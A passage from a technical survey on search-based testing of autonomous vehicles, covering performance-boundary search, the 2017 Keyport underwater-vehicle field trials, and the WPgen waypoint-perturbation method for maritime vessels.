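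When the same scenario can end in either success or failure, the boundary also has to be defined. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) places it where a fitted curve for the probability of success crosses one half, and adds an interval to allow for variation between runs. The paper tests simulated driving agents and names performance-boundary search as the earlier work closest to its goal. Its method varies one measured factor at a time, such as the width of the gap between two parked cars, so each setting can be repeated without many runs. Testing twelve widths three times each takes only 36 runs per agent. RAPT can find boundaries that depend on several conditions together, but it rarely has enough runs to repeat each scenario.

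Bulat and colleagues also draw two curves for each agent, one for the probability that it attempts the gap and one for the probability that it gets through without contact. At the four widths they had classed as blocked, the agent TFv6 stopped in all 12 runs and the agent BridgeDrive drove into the obstruction in all 12, so a single success rate would be zero for both.

The distinction between decisions and their execution also matters underwater. To study noise in the UUV simulation, Mullins varied five conditions (start time and the positions of one obstacle and one no-go area) over 40,000 scenarios. In many of the scenarios with uncertain outcomes, the vehicle followed almost the same route each time and only sometimes clipped the edge of a no-go area. The software had made the same decisions on every run, but small errors in position changed whether the run was judged safe.

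In one scenario, the vehicle had an even chance of returning safely or hitting an obstacle on the way back, because slight errors in its position estimate affected when it turned for home. RAPT is meant to find this kind of change, but the mission verdict varied less here than in scenarios where only the route shifted slightly. The vehicle's closest distance to the survey area, a continuous measure, did vary sharply. A search for disagreement in the yes-or-no verdicts would have missed this scenario.

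### Looking beneath the verdicts

Mullins and colleagues increased the drift of the simulated navigation system to show how much noise can affect the test results. With no drift, the boundaries appear as clear lines on a map of the testing space. With a drift of 0.3 metres per second they broaden and scatter, and at one metre per second nearly the whole space counts as boundary. The last setting is extreme, since a steady drift in one direction would put the position estimate 600 metres off after ten minutes.

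To solve this, they look for boundaries in the continuous measures that underlie the verdicts. The UUV simulation recorded 66 of these, and the original method was too slow to cluster on all of them at once. The new method, sub-clustering, works down the score tree instead. It first sorts the runs by the verdicts at the top, then sorts each resulting group by the scores one level down, and continues to the bottom. For example, it splits the runs that failed on safety into those that hit an obstacle and those that never reached the recovery point. The groups become smaller at every level, so each step takes less time.

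To show the boundaries for one measure, the program merges all the groups with the same value of that measure. An engineer can therefore examine collisions with a single obstacle without repeating the analysis. Mullins found 153 distinct types of sub-cluster in 853,000 runs. Processing all 66 measures took about 20 seconds, compared with about two hours for the original method. The text gives 863,000 runs for this comparison, but the label on the timing chart gives 30,000, so the number of runs timed is uncertain.

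Noise blurred the sub-boundaries much less than the original boundaries. Mullins and colleagues trained a classifier to separate the two sides of each boundary, reasoning that the sides of a sharp boundary are easy to tell apart. For the original boundaries, the classifier's error grew with the drift until it did no better than chance. For boundaries in the distances to the waypoint and the recovery point, the error stayed about constant. In one comparison, a pair from the yes-or-no verdicts differed only in whether the vehicle touched a no-go area, while in a pair from the continuous measures the vehicle made different decisions about when to head for home.

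A vehicle can be unsafe even when its sub-boundaries are stable. At the highest drift, the vehicle kept missing its target even though the sub-boundaries did not move. Its decisions were consistent, but its navigation was too poor to carry them out. The sub-boundaries are therefore useful to a developer trying to fix the decision-making, but an operator about to launch the vehicle still needs the verdicts.

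Sub-clustering also works only on runs the search has already made. If the search used the top-level verdicts, most of its samples lie near the boundaries between those verdicts. Few lie near the sub-boundaries, so the sub-boundary pairs are far apart and hard to interpret. Searching on all the detailed measures at once would spread the runs too thinly, so Mullins recommends two rounds. The first searches on the top-level verdicts and uses sub-clustering to identify interesting behaviour, and the second searches on the few measures that matter for that behaviour. This would still miss a decision change that does not show up in the first round.

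### A neural network in place of the vehicle's software

Mullins used a small neural network to imitate the vehicle's software so that the imitation would run quickly. The network took in the remaining battery charge, the directions and distances to the waypoint and the recovery point, and a full circle of sonar readings. It output the speed and heading that the original software would have commanded.

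Training such a network only on recordings of the original software's commands failed badly. The resulting network ended in the same performance mode as the original in 6 per cent of missions, and its path was off by 525 metres on average. Yet by the first round of training, every version of the network predicted at least 97.5 per cent of individual commands correctly.

The vehicle travels in a straight line for most of a mission, so a network can predict nearly every command correctly and still get the few important turns wrong. Its small errors also take the vehicle into situations that are not in the recordings, where its next commands are worse.

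A method called DAgger (dataset aggregation) avoids this. The network steers the simulated vehicle, and the original software computes the action it would have taken at each point. The network then trains on those corrections, including ones for situations that only its own mistakes produced. Mullins's variant, Q-DAgger, keeps only the moments where the network's predictions were least accurate, which are mostly decisions such as turning to avoid an obstacle.

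The task was simpler than the 18-condition mission, with only seven conditions: the positions of the obstacles and the starting battery level. DAgger matched the original software's performance mode in 85 per cent of missions, with an average path error of 70 metres. Q-DAgger, which kept only the worst-predicted half of the new data, matched it in 84 per cent, with an average error of 61 metres. Q-DAgger trained in about two and a half hours, compared with nearly eight for DAgger. Both methods levelled off after about 15 rounds, or 50 to 75 missions with corrections from the original software.

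The trained network computed 100 commands in about 0.004 seconds, while the original UUV software took 0.49 seconds, so the network was more than 100 times faster. A whole simulation speeds up by less because the simulator still has to model the vehicle's motion and sonar.

Mullins then compared performance boundaries over 5,000 evenly spread scenarios and found that 86.8 per cent of the network's boundary regions matched those of the original software. About 95 per cent of the scenarios in which the network behaved wrongly lay near a boundary. The network had the most trouble with missions in which the original software aborted early and sent the vehicle home, and it caused slightly more collisions than the original.

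Because the network's errors lie near the boundaries, an engineer can trust it far from a boundary and check it close to one. But a boundary search puts most of its runs where the network is least reliable. Mullins therefore proposes using both the network and the original software. The original software would supply 50 to 100 missions for training, the network would run about 6,000 scenarios to locate the boundaries, and the original software would then rerun about 100 scenarios near them. This would replace thousands of slow runs with a few hundred at most. His experiments tested whether the network was accurate enough for this procedure but did not carry it out.

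The final check would catch boundaries that exist only in the network but miss those that exist only in the original software, because no scenario near them would be on the list to rerun. Mullins could detect both kinds of error only because he had run the original software on all 5,000 scenarios, which the network is meant to avoid. The risk of missing a boundary is greatest for rare failures, since 50 to 100 training missions may not contain any.

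Both the search and the imitation also rely on the vehicle's software staying the same. When Mullins applied RAPT to a vehicle that was still learning, the choice of tests changed what it learned. Some testing strategies made the vehicle more robust, while others kept its training from converging. If the software changes during the search, the boundaries found in early batches may no longer exist by the end.

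## The water trials at Keyport in November 2017

RAPT had found all of these boundaries in simulation. From 14 to 17 November 2017, Mullins and the rest of the RAPT team ran ten of its scenarios on a real UUV at the Naval Undersea Warfare Center in Keyport, Washington. They could make at most 24 runs in the water. Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2017) write in *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* that military ranges can carry out only a very limited number of live tests on increasingly complex systems.

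The ten scenarios formed five boundary pairs. Running both scenarios in a pair tests more than running one, because it can show whether there is a boundary between them. If the vehicle behaves differently in the two, as the simulator predicted, a real boundary lies between them. If it behaves the same way in both, the boundary is somewhere else or doesn't exist.

The trials were also the final demonstration of a development programme funded by the US Defense Department's Test Resource Management Center. The detailed account is a chapter of Mullins's dissertation, so it comes from someone who built the tool. It contains several contradictions, some of which affect what the results mean. Mullins and colleagues did not discuss the trials in their 2019 article.

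### The vehicle and its mission

The vehicle was an OceanServer Iver2. It is about 1.5 metres long and 15 centimetres across, weighs about 27 kilograms, and has four fins and a rear thruster. It navigates with GPS, a compass, an inertial unit and a Doppler velocity log, which uses reflected sound to measure speed over the seabed.

To make the simulator match this vehicle, the team measured its buoyancy, drag and speed in Chesapeake Bay, and how quickly different motor loads drained the battery. They made new tidal files for Keyport from the records of nearby oceanographic stations, averaging the data for September and November, when they had scheduled the field tests. They also added realistic drift to the simulated navigation.

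The mission was a reduced version of the 18-condition survey, with 13 conditions:

- the start time, between midnight and noon
- the opening time and length of the transmission window
- the position of the transmission area (two conditions)
- the position of a large no-go area (two conditions)
- the positions of two barriers (four conditions)
- the order of the survey areas
- the battery charge at the start

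The vehicle also had waypoints to pass through, but missing one did not count against the mission. Surfacing outside the transmission area or its time window counted as a safety failure.

The team had left out three small obstacles because they took up six conditions and seldom changed the vehicle's behaviour. They had also moved everything closer together so that each run would take less than 30 minutes. But Mullins says the transmission window opened between 30 and 60 minutes after the start. The vehicle had to surface during that window, so one of the two figures is probably wrong.

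The team had no practical way to put the 700-metre barriers in the water, and the Iver2 had no sonar that could have detected them. The team therefore replaced the barriers with virtual no-go areas and changed the software so that a simulated sonar would detect these areas as the vehicle approached. The vehicle travelled through open water and steered round them.

### From 150,000 scenarios to five pairs

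The team generated 150,000 scenarios, of which about 123,000 ran to completion. The others were invalid or failed on the computing cluster. The vehicle finished its mission in 93 per cent of the completed runs and broke a safety rule in 57 per cent, so it did both in at least half. The adaptive search had chosen most of the scenarios, so these shares are not failure rates.

Mullins attributes the high rate of mission success to the smaller operating area, which made the barriers and the tide less of a problem. A vehicle that started with its battery more than 16 per cent charged nearly always completed its mission, unless the transmission window closed before it arrived.

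Most collisions occurred close to the waypoints or on the direct path between them. If a no-go area lay across that path, the vehicle was likely to enter it. Most of the boundary pairs between safety success and safety failure resembled those in the noise study, with almost the same route in both scenarios and a clipped no-go area in only one. The team therefore used sub-clustering to find pairs in which the software's decisions differed. They selected five:

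- In the collision pair, a no-go area lies near the first waypoint. The vehicle neither avoids the area nor gives up the waypoint when the two are too close together.
- In the waypoint pair, a no-go area lies near the second waypoint. If it is very close, the vehicle gives up the waypoint. If it is slightly farther away, the vehicle tries to reach the waypoint and enters the no-go area.
- In the survey pair, the transmission window determines whether the vehicle finishes its survey areas or leaves early to transmit.
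- In the battery pair, the starting charge determines whether the vehicle returns to an unfinished survey area after transmitting or goes straight to the recovery point.
- In the transmission pair, the vehicle transmits before it has completed its survey areas. In one scenario this saves enough energy for a total success, and in the other the vehicle runs short of energy and does not finish the survey.

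The waypoint pair is the oddest of these because moving the hazard farther from the waypoint makes the vehicle less safe. The extra room is enough for the software to attempt the waypoint, which the vehicle did not have to reach, but not enough for the vehicle to get there without breaking a safety rule.

Mullins says the team chose these pairs partly because they expected to reproduce them in the field. Many of the boundaries they left out were variations on the same behaviours, such as visiting the survey areas in a different order. Others came from software faults that appeared only on some runs. He considers these faults important, but the team didn't have time to test them in the water. This selection biases the five pairs towards simulated results that transfer to a real vehicle.

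### The dithering study

The main search had followed the top-level verdicts, so it included too few runs near the chosen scenarios to show what else might happen there.

They therefore simulated 2,000 variants of each chosen scenario, adding random noise to its conditions, and looked for new boundaries among the results. Mullins calls this a dithering study. They used it to find out what else the vehicle might do if conditions in the water differed slightly from those in the simulator.

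For nearly all the scenarios, the nearest boundary turned out to be much closer than the main search had indicated. The dithering study gives a separate distance for each scenario in a pair:

| Pair | Boundary distance in the main search | Boundary distances in the dithering study |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.259 | 0.101 and 0.256 |
| Waypoint | 0.340 | 0.050 and 0.042 |
| Survey | 0.247 | 0.050 and 0.042 |
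| Battery | 0.253 | 0.052 and 0.073 |
| Transmission | 0.295 | 0.054 and 0.073 |

If every condition runs from 0 to 1 and the difference is spread evenly over all 13, a distance of 0.25 means a change of about 7 per cent of each range, which is 50 minutes for the start time. A distance of 0.05 means about 1.4 per cent, or ten minutes. Some of the individual values may be wrong, because Mullins's table repeats the survey pair's scenario numbers for the battery pair and lists identical dithering distances for the waypoint and survey pairs.

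The boundaries near the collision and transmission pairs were the kind the team had meant to test. The waypoint pair also lay near a second boundary, which depended on fuel. After transmitting, the vehicle resumed its survey if it had enough fuel and otherwise went to the recovery point. This decision was independent of the one about the waypoint, and Mullins calls such boundaries orthogonal. An error in the simulated fuel use could therefore change the later part of the route without invalidating the test, because the vehicle would still give up the waypoint in one scenario and attempt it in the other.

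The survey and battery pairs were more fragile. Around them in the testing space, several behaviours occupied thin, adjacent layers, an arrangement Mullins describes as parallel boundaries. Near the survey pair, a tiny change in the length of the transmission window could change whether the vehicle completed one, two or three survey areas. If the real vehicle ran a little faster or slower than the simulated one, both scenarios in a pair could fall in the same layer and produce the same behaviour, or they could straddle a different boundary from the intended one.

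The team made a modified version of each pair in which the two scenarios differed more. In the survey pair, they lengthened the transmission window in one scenario and shortened it in the other. In the battery pair, they raised one starting charge and lowered the other. They planned to run the original scenarios first and switch to the modified ones only if the vehicle did not do what the simulator had predicted.

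### Execution bias

At Keyport the team soon found that the currents barely matched those in the tidal files. The Iver2 also travelled at a different speed from the simulated vehicle. Mullins says that, as a result, it behaved as if the time windows were later and the battery fuller than they were. He calls this execution bias, a difference between simulation and hardware that shifts all the results in the same way. Random noise, by contrast, makes repeated runs of one scenario differ from each other.

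He suggests treating the bias as a movement of every performance boundary in the testing space. With $F$ again standing for the system under test, one way to write this is

$$F_{\text{water}}(X) \approx F_{\text{sim}}(X + b)$$

where $b$ is the same shift for every scenario $X$. Suppose that in simulation the vehicle goes home after transmitting if it started with less than 20 per cent charge and resumes the survey if it started with more. Scenarios at 19 and 21 per cent then form a boundary pair. If the real vehicle performs as though it had three percentage points more charge, these scenarios act like 22 and 24 per cent, and the vehicle resumes the survey in both. The boundary is still there, but it has moved to 17 per cent. Lowering the 19 per cent scenario to 15 would reveal it.

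This creates a trade-off in choosing pairs of scenarios for a field test. Two nearly identical scenarios make it easier to work out why the outcome changed, but a small bias can push both to the same side of the boundary. Scenarios that are further apart can stay on opposite sides under a larger bias, but they locate the boundary less precisely.

A constant shift is also a simplification, because the effect of a wrong tidal current depends on the start time and the route. The current may help the vehicle on one leg and hinder it on another, so a correction that works for one pair may be wrong for the next.

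Mullins contradicts himself about the Iver2's speed. When he introduces the bias, he says the vehicle ran faster than the simulator had commanded, but in his account of the survey pair he says its slower speed made it leave for the transmission area earlier than predicted, and he refers to its slower speeds again in the discussion. The two errors would have opposite effects. Suppose a survey takes 30 minutes in simulation and the vehicle has to leave for the transmission area after 32. A vehicle that is 10 per cent faster would finish in about 27 minutes, while one that is 10 per cent slower would need about 33 and have to leave with the survey unfinished.

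Both statements could be true if he means speed over the seabed, since a current may have sped the vehicle up on some runs and slowed it down on others. He doesn't offer this explanation, and without a record of the speeds, the direction of the bias in each pair is unknown.

He is also inconsistent about where the tidal files came from. In the chapter's introduction he says the team created them, but in his account of the trials he calls them files "which were provided". He doesn't explain why they were so wrong, but the averaging may be the cause. High water comes roughly 50 minutes later each day, so averaging by time of day over a month would cancel out much of the tide.

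The simulator modeled speed and current incorrectly, even though the team had tried especially hard to get them right. The Chesapeake Bay measurements and the station data had been reasonable preparation.

### What the vehicle did in each pair

The collision pair went as the simulator had predicted. The vehicle failed to give up the waypoint and entered the no-go area. Mullins calls these runs "an unmitigated success" because they confirmed the boundary and directly reproduced the simulated behaviour.

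In the waypoint pair, the vehicle again made the predicted choice about the second waypoint. The rest of the route differed from the original simulation because the vehicle carried out the mission faster and with more fuel left than expected. The team had anticipated this result in the dithering study, and the boundary they wanted to test was still visible.

The original survey pair did not work. The vehicle headed for the transmission area earlier than predicted, and both scenarios fell on the same side of the boundary. The team then used the modified versions, which Mullins reports confirmed the boundary. It is less clear what the team changed. In his account of this pair, Mullins says they lengthened one transmission window and shortened the other, but in his discussion of the results he says they adjusted the survey and battery pairs by reducing the fuel.

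The battery pair failed at first for the same reason. Its two scenarios were extremely close in every condition, so a small bias gave both the same outcome. After the team reduced the starting charge in one of them, the vehicle decided not to resume the survey, as intended, but it turned back earlier than in the original simulation. The team had underestimated how sensitive the outcome was to the starting charge and the transmission time.

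Unsafe weather cut short the work on the transmission pair, and the team ran each of the two scenarios only once. The vehicle reproduced the simulated results in both. One run of each scenario can't show whether the vehicle would do so again, as Koopman and Wagner's warning about repeatability suggests.

The team planned to run each of the ten scenarios twice, which would have used 20 of the 24 runs, and to keep the other four for surprises. Mullins does not report how many runs the team completed or how often each scenario came out as predicted. His plots overlay the tracks of all the field runs for a scenario. A count would have been more useful, since a behaviour that appears in both of two runs is better evidence than one that appears in only one of them.

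### Whether the trials validated the simulation

Mullins concludes that the trials validated the simulation results because the vehicle exhibited all the targeted behaviours, which is true only in a limited sense. Two of the five pairs matched the original simulation, one of them on a single run. In the waypoint pair, the targeted decision matched the simulation, but the later route differed. The survey and battery pairs showed their boundaries only after the team changed the scenarios.

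He replies to this objection that either the original search or the dithering study had predicted each behaviour seen in the water. Before the trials, the team had also prepared for the survey and battery pairs to fail, so the changes were not simply an attempt to rescue a bad result.

The dithering study correctly identified the survey and battery pairs as the most likely to go wrong, and it predicted that the waypoint pair would survive a change in fuel use. These predictions are useful to an engineer with only 24 runs.

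But a prediction that allows several outcomes is easier to satisfy than one that allows only one. For the survey pair, the dithering study had found that the vehicle might complete one, two or three survey areas, so almost any result would have agreed with it. The study also couldn't predict which outcome would occur, because nobody knew the direction of the bias until the vehicle was in the water.

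The team could have made a stronger case by rerunning the ten scenarios in the simulator with the currents and speeds from the trials. If the simulated tracks had then matched those from the water, execution bias would have been a good explanation for the differences. Mullins reports no such check, but he recommends developing an automatic way to estimate the bias and apply it to the predictions during a trial.

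The trials only weakly support another of his claims, that a scenario's distance from a boundary measures how certain an engineer can be of the outcome. Testing this would require scenarios both far from any boundary and close to one, but the team selected all ten as members of boundary pairs. The results fit the claim only roughly. The collision pair lay farthest from its nearest boundaries and matched the simulation, while the waypoint, survey and battery pairs lay much closer to theirs and partly or wholly failed to match it. But the transmission pair was about as close as the battery pair and matched perfectly on its one run.

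The trials also did not compare the generated tests with tests written by hand. An engineer might well have thought to put a no-go area next to a waypoint without running a search. The battery and survey pairs would have been harder to invent because they depend on how the starting charge, the transmission window and the route interact. But these were the pairs that needed changes.

The Iver2 ran the laboratory's own Autonomy Toolkit as a stand-in for an operational vehicle's software, and members of the RAPT team had developed software of this kind for the project. The trials therefore don't show how well the method works on another company's software.

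The simulator and the vehicle ran the same software, which also made agreement more likely, because the program should usually make the same decisions when given the same inputs. The trials therefore mainly tested whether the simulator supplied realistic inputs, such as position, remaining charge and time. Its values for the tides and the vehicle's speed were not realistic.

### What virtual obstacles leave out

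Virtual obstacles let testers challenge a vehicle with less risk of losing it. In the collision pair, the simulator predicted that the vehicle would enter a forbidden area, which a crew would be reluctant to try with a solid object. Because there was nothing to hit, the vehicle could fail, continue its mission and return.

However, the trials did not test how the vehicle detects obstacles. A real sonar can miss an object, detect it late or pick up echoes from the surface and the seabed. A simulated sonar produces these errors only if someone has programmed them. Many real collisions might begin with such an error, which the Keyport trials could not have revealed.

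Virtual obstacles also change the effect of navigation errors. A real sonar measures where an obstacle is relative to the vehicle, so a vehicle that has misjudged its own location can still steer round the obstacle. A simulated sonar calculates that relative position from the vehicle's estimate of its own location. If the estimate is 50 metres off, the virtual obstacle is effectively 50 metres from where the tester put it. Unless the tester checks the track against an independent measurement of position, the vehicle may appear to have safely passed an obstacle that its true track went straight through.

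The method also requires access to the vehicle's software, even though the search treats that software as a black box. The RAPT team could modify their own program to accept detections from a simulated sonar. An engineer testing a closed commercial system would need either an input that accepts simulated sensor data or the manufacturer's help.

None of this undermines the tests of energy and timing, which used a real battery in real currents. A follow-up trial could have used a vehicle with a working sonar and a few small, soft targets. The targets could not have reproduced the 700-metre barriers, but the trial would have tested whether the vehicle reacted to real echoes as it did to simulated ones.

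### The claim to be first, and later use

Mullins describes the work as the first to use search-based testing to generate field tests, and says all earlier research had stayed in simulation. His literature review supports this within its scope, which covers searches for collisions between aircraft, tests of driverless cars, and tests of ground robots navigating three-dimensional virtual worlds. The search-based studies he describes there ran in simulation. In earlier work, Schultz and colleagues also tested their method on vehicle simulators.

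Published research can't establish whether the Keyport trials were the first of their kind, because companies and military laboratories may have taken scenarios from a search to a test range without publishing the results. The answer also depends on what counts as search-based testing, since an engineer who runs a thousand simulations and takes the worst few to the range is doing something similar by hand. It is safer to call Keyport an early, documented case of testing a real vehicle on search-generated scenarios.

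The tool stayed at Keyport. Mullins says in one chapter that the software "has now been deployed" there and would help design more UUV tests, but in another that installation was still under way. According to an author biography in the article by Mullins and colleagues, Johan Stewart, an engineer on the team, led the installation. Mullins rates the software at technology readiness level 6, which means a prototype has worked in a realistic environment but is not yet a finished operational system.

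There is little public evidence of what happened next. The trade publisher UST Media names RAPT as an example of safety-testing tools that are "already available and in use". This suggests continued interest in the tool, but it is much weaker evidence than a published test of a particular vehicle that reports the scenarios and outcomes.

The same laboratory also developed PAT, a tool for the navigation of uncrewed surface vessels. According to Johns Hopkins APL, several Navy programmes have used it, including those for Sea Hunter and Sea Hawk. Before PAT, experts stood on the bridge during manoeuvring tests and graded the vessel by hand. They did not always agree, and some captains expected a turn of 25 degrees where others wanted 30. PAT standardises how a run is graded, whereas RAPT chooses which scenarios to run, so the Navy's use of PAT is not evidence that it has adopted RAPT's search.

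## Small route changes that mislead simulated vessels

At Keyport, wrong values for the current and the vehicle's speed changed how the vehicle carried out its plan. Changes to the plan itself can also make a vessel navigate badly. In *Search-Based Generation of Waypoints for Triggering Self-Adaptations in Maritime Autonomous Vessels*, Nylænder, Arrieta and colleagues (2025) present WPgen, which searches for small shifts in a vessel's planned waypoints that have this effect. They tested it only in simulation, on models of one ship and two underwater vehicles.

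The work is part of RoboSAPIENS, a European project on self-adaptive robots, whose software changes its own behaviour when something unexpected happens. The software must detect the problem, plan a change, check that the change is safe and carry it out. To test these steps, developers need situations in which the robot should adapt, and WPgen is meant to generate them.

### Two objectives that conflict

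A search for bad navigation alone could scatter the waypoints as widely as its limits allow, which would reveal little about the planned mission. A search for closeness to the plan alone would simply return the plan. WPgen therefore gives each route two scores:

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert w_i - w_i^{o} \rVert^2}, \qquad U = \sum_{i=1}^{N-1} \frac{|s_i|}{\lVert w_{i+1}^{o} - w_i^{o} \rVert}$$

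Here $w_i^{o}$ is a planned waypoint, $w_i$ is the same waypoint after the search moves it, and $|s_i|$ is the number of positions the simulator records on the leg between two waypoints. This count is a proxy for the distance travelled. $D$ measures how far the route has moved from the plan, and $U$ is meant to measure how unstable the navigation is. The search favours routes with small $D$ and large $U$.

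These aims conflict because larger displacements usually make worse navigation possible. Suppose route A has a $D$ of 50 and a $U$ of 7, route B has 80 and 9, and route C has 90 and 8. B is better than C on both scores, so B dominates C. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A is closer to the plan and B causes worse navigation. A and B are therefore the non-dominated solutions, also called the Pareto front.

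The engineer receives the whole set and can decide after the search how much displacement is acceptable. A single combined score would have required that decision beforehand, as the penalty per fault does in a minimal-fault search. The planned route is always in the set because no other route has a $D$ of 0.

### How WPgen generates routes

WPgen keeps the starting point fixed and varies the coordinates of every later waypoint. The ship's route has six waypoints in two dimensions, which gives 10 coordinates to vary, and each underwater vehicle's route has seven in three dimensions, which gives 18. Each coordinate can change by up to 400 for the ship and 150 for the underwater vehicles. WPgen discards any route with consecutive waypoints too close together for the vessel to manoeuvre between them.

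The search uses NSGA-II with a population of ten routes. Crossover exchanges whole waypoints between two parents, and mutation shifts individual coordinates. NSGA-II then pools the parents with their offspring and keeps the non-dominated routes. If there are fewer than ten, it adds the routes that are non-dominated among the rest, and repeats this until it has ten. When it must choose between routes of equal rank, it keeps those whose scores differ most from the others. The search simulates 10,000 routes over 1,000 generations.

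Nylænder and colleagues compared three ways of creating the first generation:

- The seeded version copies the planned route and moves one randomly chosen waypoint. It may then make further moves, each less likely than the last, so half the routes get one move and three in eight get two.
- The random-start version places every waypoint at random within its permitted range.
- The combined version creates half the routes by each method.

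All three also include the planned route. The baseline was a random search that tried the same number of routes.

### One displaced waypoint

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. A vehicle has three waypoints in a straight line, 200 metres apart, and its tightest turn has a radius of 50 metres. The search moves the middle waypoint 100 metres to one side, so $D$ is 100. The vehicle now has to turn by 53 degrees at that waypoint. If it starts turning only when it gets there, it swings wide of the next leg by

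$$50 \times (1 - \cos 53^\circ) \approx 20 \text{ metres}$$

On the planned route it would have gone straight ahead.

This swing hardly affects $U$. If the simulator records one position per metre, the planned route has a $U$ of 2. The displaced waypoint lengthens each leg to about 224 metres, but the formula still divides by the planned 200, so even perfect steering along the new route would give 2.24. The swing adds about 8 metres of travel, which raises $U$ by another 0.04. The search can therefore raise $U$ mainly by lengthening the legs, without making the vehicle steer worse. Dividing by the new leg lengths would remove this effect.

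The formula may also score the worst failures too low. A vehicle that misses a waypoint completes fewer legs, so the sum has fewer terms. Unless the vehicle wanders for a long time first, its $U$ could be lower than that of a vehicle that wobbles through the whole route.

### Results on the ship and the underwater vehicles

The models came from the *Marine Systems Simulator (MSS)* of Fossen and Perez (2004), a Matlab library for simulating ships and underwater vehicles. Mariner is a surface ship 160 metres long, Remus100 is a small underwater survey vehicle, and Nspauv is a 5.3-metre underwater vehicle from the US Naval Postgraduate School. Nylænder and colleagues ran each of the four methods 30 times on each vessel, for a total of 360 searches and 3.6 million simulated routes.

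They compared the methods by hypervolume, which in two dimensions is the area that the non-dominated routes cover relative to a poor reference point. With the reference point at a $D$ of 100 and a $U$ of 5, route A from the earlier example covers $50 \times 2 = 100$ and route B covers $20 \times 4 = 80$. These areas overlap by 40, so the total is $100 + 80 - 40 = 140$. Route C adds nothing because B already covers its area. A search gets a larger hypervolume by finding worse navigation at the same displacement, or equally bad navigation at a smaller one.

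| Vessel | Hypervolume compared with random search | Unstable legs | Missed waypoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mariner (ship) | All three versions better | 81–83% | 0% |
| Remus100 (underwater) | Combined and random-start better, seeded worse | 20–25% | 5–7% |
| Nspauv (underwater) | No significant difference | 18–25% | 2–6% |

Every significant difference from random search was large by the usual convention, meaning that if one run of each method is picked at random, the better method has the larger hypervolume at least 71 per cent of the time. The three versions differed significantly only on Remus100, where the seeded version was worse than the other two. With only ten routes in the population, the seeded version may have stayed too close to the plan to find the larger displacements that unsettled this vehicle.

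Random search is a weak baseline on this measure. If it draws every coordinate evenly from its range, a typical route has a $D$ of about 730 for the ship and 370 for the underwater vehicles, so it almost never produces a route close to the plan. WPgen still did no better than random search on Nspauv. Nylænder and colleagues conclude that random search is sufficient for that vehicle, but the tie could also mean that both methods did badly. A better baseline would make small random changes to the planned route.

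The shares of unstable legs are harder to interpret. Nylænder and colleagues classified a leg as unstable if at least one of the vessel's angles oscillated repeatedly, as when it rolls from side to side. The search maximised a different quantity, $U$. They give no shares for random search or the planned route. Mariner may oscillate on four-fifths of its legs whatever its waypoints are, and a single simulation of the planned route would have shown whether it does.

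They also counted how many different combinations of stable, unstable and missed legs each version produced. The random-start version produced the most on all three vessels, with 13 per cent of the 40 possible combinations for Mariner and 75 per cent of the 74 for Nspauv. The Nspauv figure is about 55 combinations, more than a population of ten routes can contain, so they probably pooled routes from several generations or runs.

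### Whether waypoints would move like this in use

WPgen changes a mission input but not the sea conditions. Nylænder and colleagues tested all three vessels in a fixed environment, so their results don't show how the vessels would perform on any of the routes in a different current.

They suggest that wind, currents or an obstacle across the planned path could cause such changes to the waypoints. The obstacle is the most convincing cause, because software that plans a route around it may well create new waypoints. A current pushes the vehicle off course but leaves the waypoints where they are. A constant error in the vehicle's position estimate would in effect shift all later waypoints by the same distance in the same direction, preserving the route's shape. WPgen moves each waypoint separately, so it produces bends that neither a current nor a constant position error would.

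Operators also move waypoints on purpose. The documentation for *Waypoint*, a mission behaviour used by the Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute (MBARI), lists settings that place the target at a chosen distance and bearing from its nominal position. An operator could easily enter a wrong value, and the mistake would probably affect a single waypoint. Such an error is closest to the changes that the seeded version tries at the start of its search.

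The displacements are also large for small vehicles. Nylænder and colleagues give no unit for the limits of 400 and 150, but they are probably metres, because munetauvsim, an underwater-vehicle simulator whose waypoint format is based on MSS, uses metres. The ship's limit is then two and a half times its length, while Nspauv's is 28 times its length. If the same limit applies to depth, the search could move a waypoint planned at 50 metres to a point above the surface. Nylænder and colleagues describe only one check, a minimum distance between waypoints. Some of the missed waypoints may therefore have been impossible to reach, as can happen when a search places an obstacle over a recovery point.

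Whether a vehicle misses a waypoint also depends on how its software defines arrival. An example in Benjamin's MIT course slides (2026) uses a capture radius of 10, a "slip radius" of 25 and a capture line through each waypoint. With the slip radius, the software counts a near miss as an arrival once the vehicle starts moving away again. With the line, it counts the waypoint as reached once the vehicle has passed it. A vehicle that passes 15 metres to one side would miss the waypoint under the 10-metre capture radius alone but reach it under either of the other rules. An engineer could therefore fix some of these failures by changing one setting.

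### When a vessel should adapt

Nylænder and colleagues treat unstable navigation on a route as a sign that the vessel should adapt. But adapting helps only if the vessel has an alternative that works better, such as a lower speed or a wider turn. WPgen tests the existing navigation software and does not try alternatives. The study could not test whether the self-adaptive software would respond correctly, because the project's industrial partners were still developing it.

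An engineer could rerun each bad route with every available adaptation. If one works, the route is a good test of whether the software chooses that adaptation. If none works, the vessel should reject the route before setting off. Nylænder and colleagues also propose checking routes in advance, which a vessel would especially need when it is out of contact underwater.

The Pareto front does not show how large a displacement must be before the vessel should adapt, because $U$ rises gradually. The boundary pairs of Mullins and colleagues are another way to find small changes that alter the outcome.

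A vehicle can also adapt only after it has gone off course. *LASSA Architecture-Based Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control of Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (2026) describes a trial of this kind that used a real vehicle and no search algorithm. The researchers removed the vehicle's lower rudder and ran it in a calm lake at depths of up to 0.3 metres. The vehicle's new plan increased the turning radius from 4 to 12 metres and cut the speed from 2 knots to 1. The settings include a threshold of 3 metres and a window of five cycles, which suggests that the vehicle replanned only after its error had been too large for several readings.

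A trigger based on tracking error can respond to a broken rudder, a strong current or a bad waypoint without having to identify the cause. But the vehicle has to go off course first, which may be too late near an obstacle. Routes from WPgen could help developers build an earlier warning if the same routes also cause trouble for the real vehicle.

### Searches on camera images and ship traffic

The same pair of objectives works for inputs other than routes. *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (Yousaf, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) tested two models, BLIP and CLIP, that could identify rubbish in an underwater robot's camera images. The paper's tool, MetaVLM, uses NSGA-II to search for the smallest changes to an image that cause the largest changes in the model's answer. It can combine six types of change, including rotation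 by up to five degrees and zooming in or out by up to 30 per cent.

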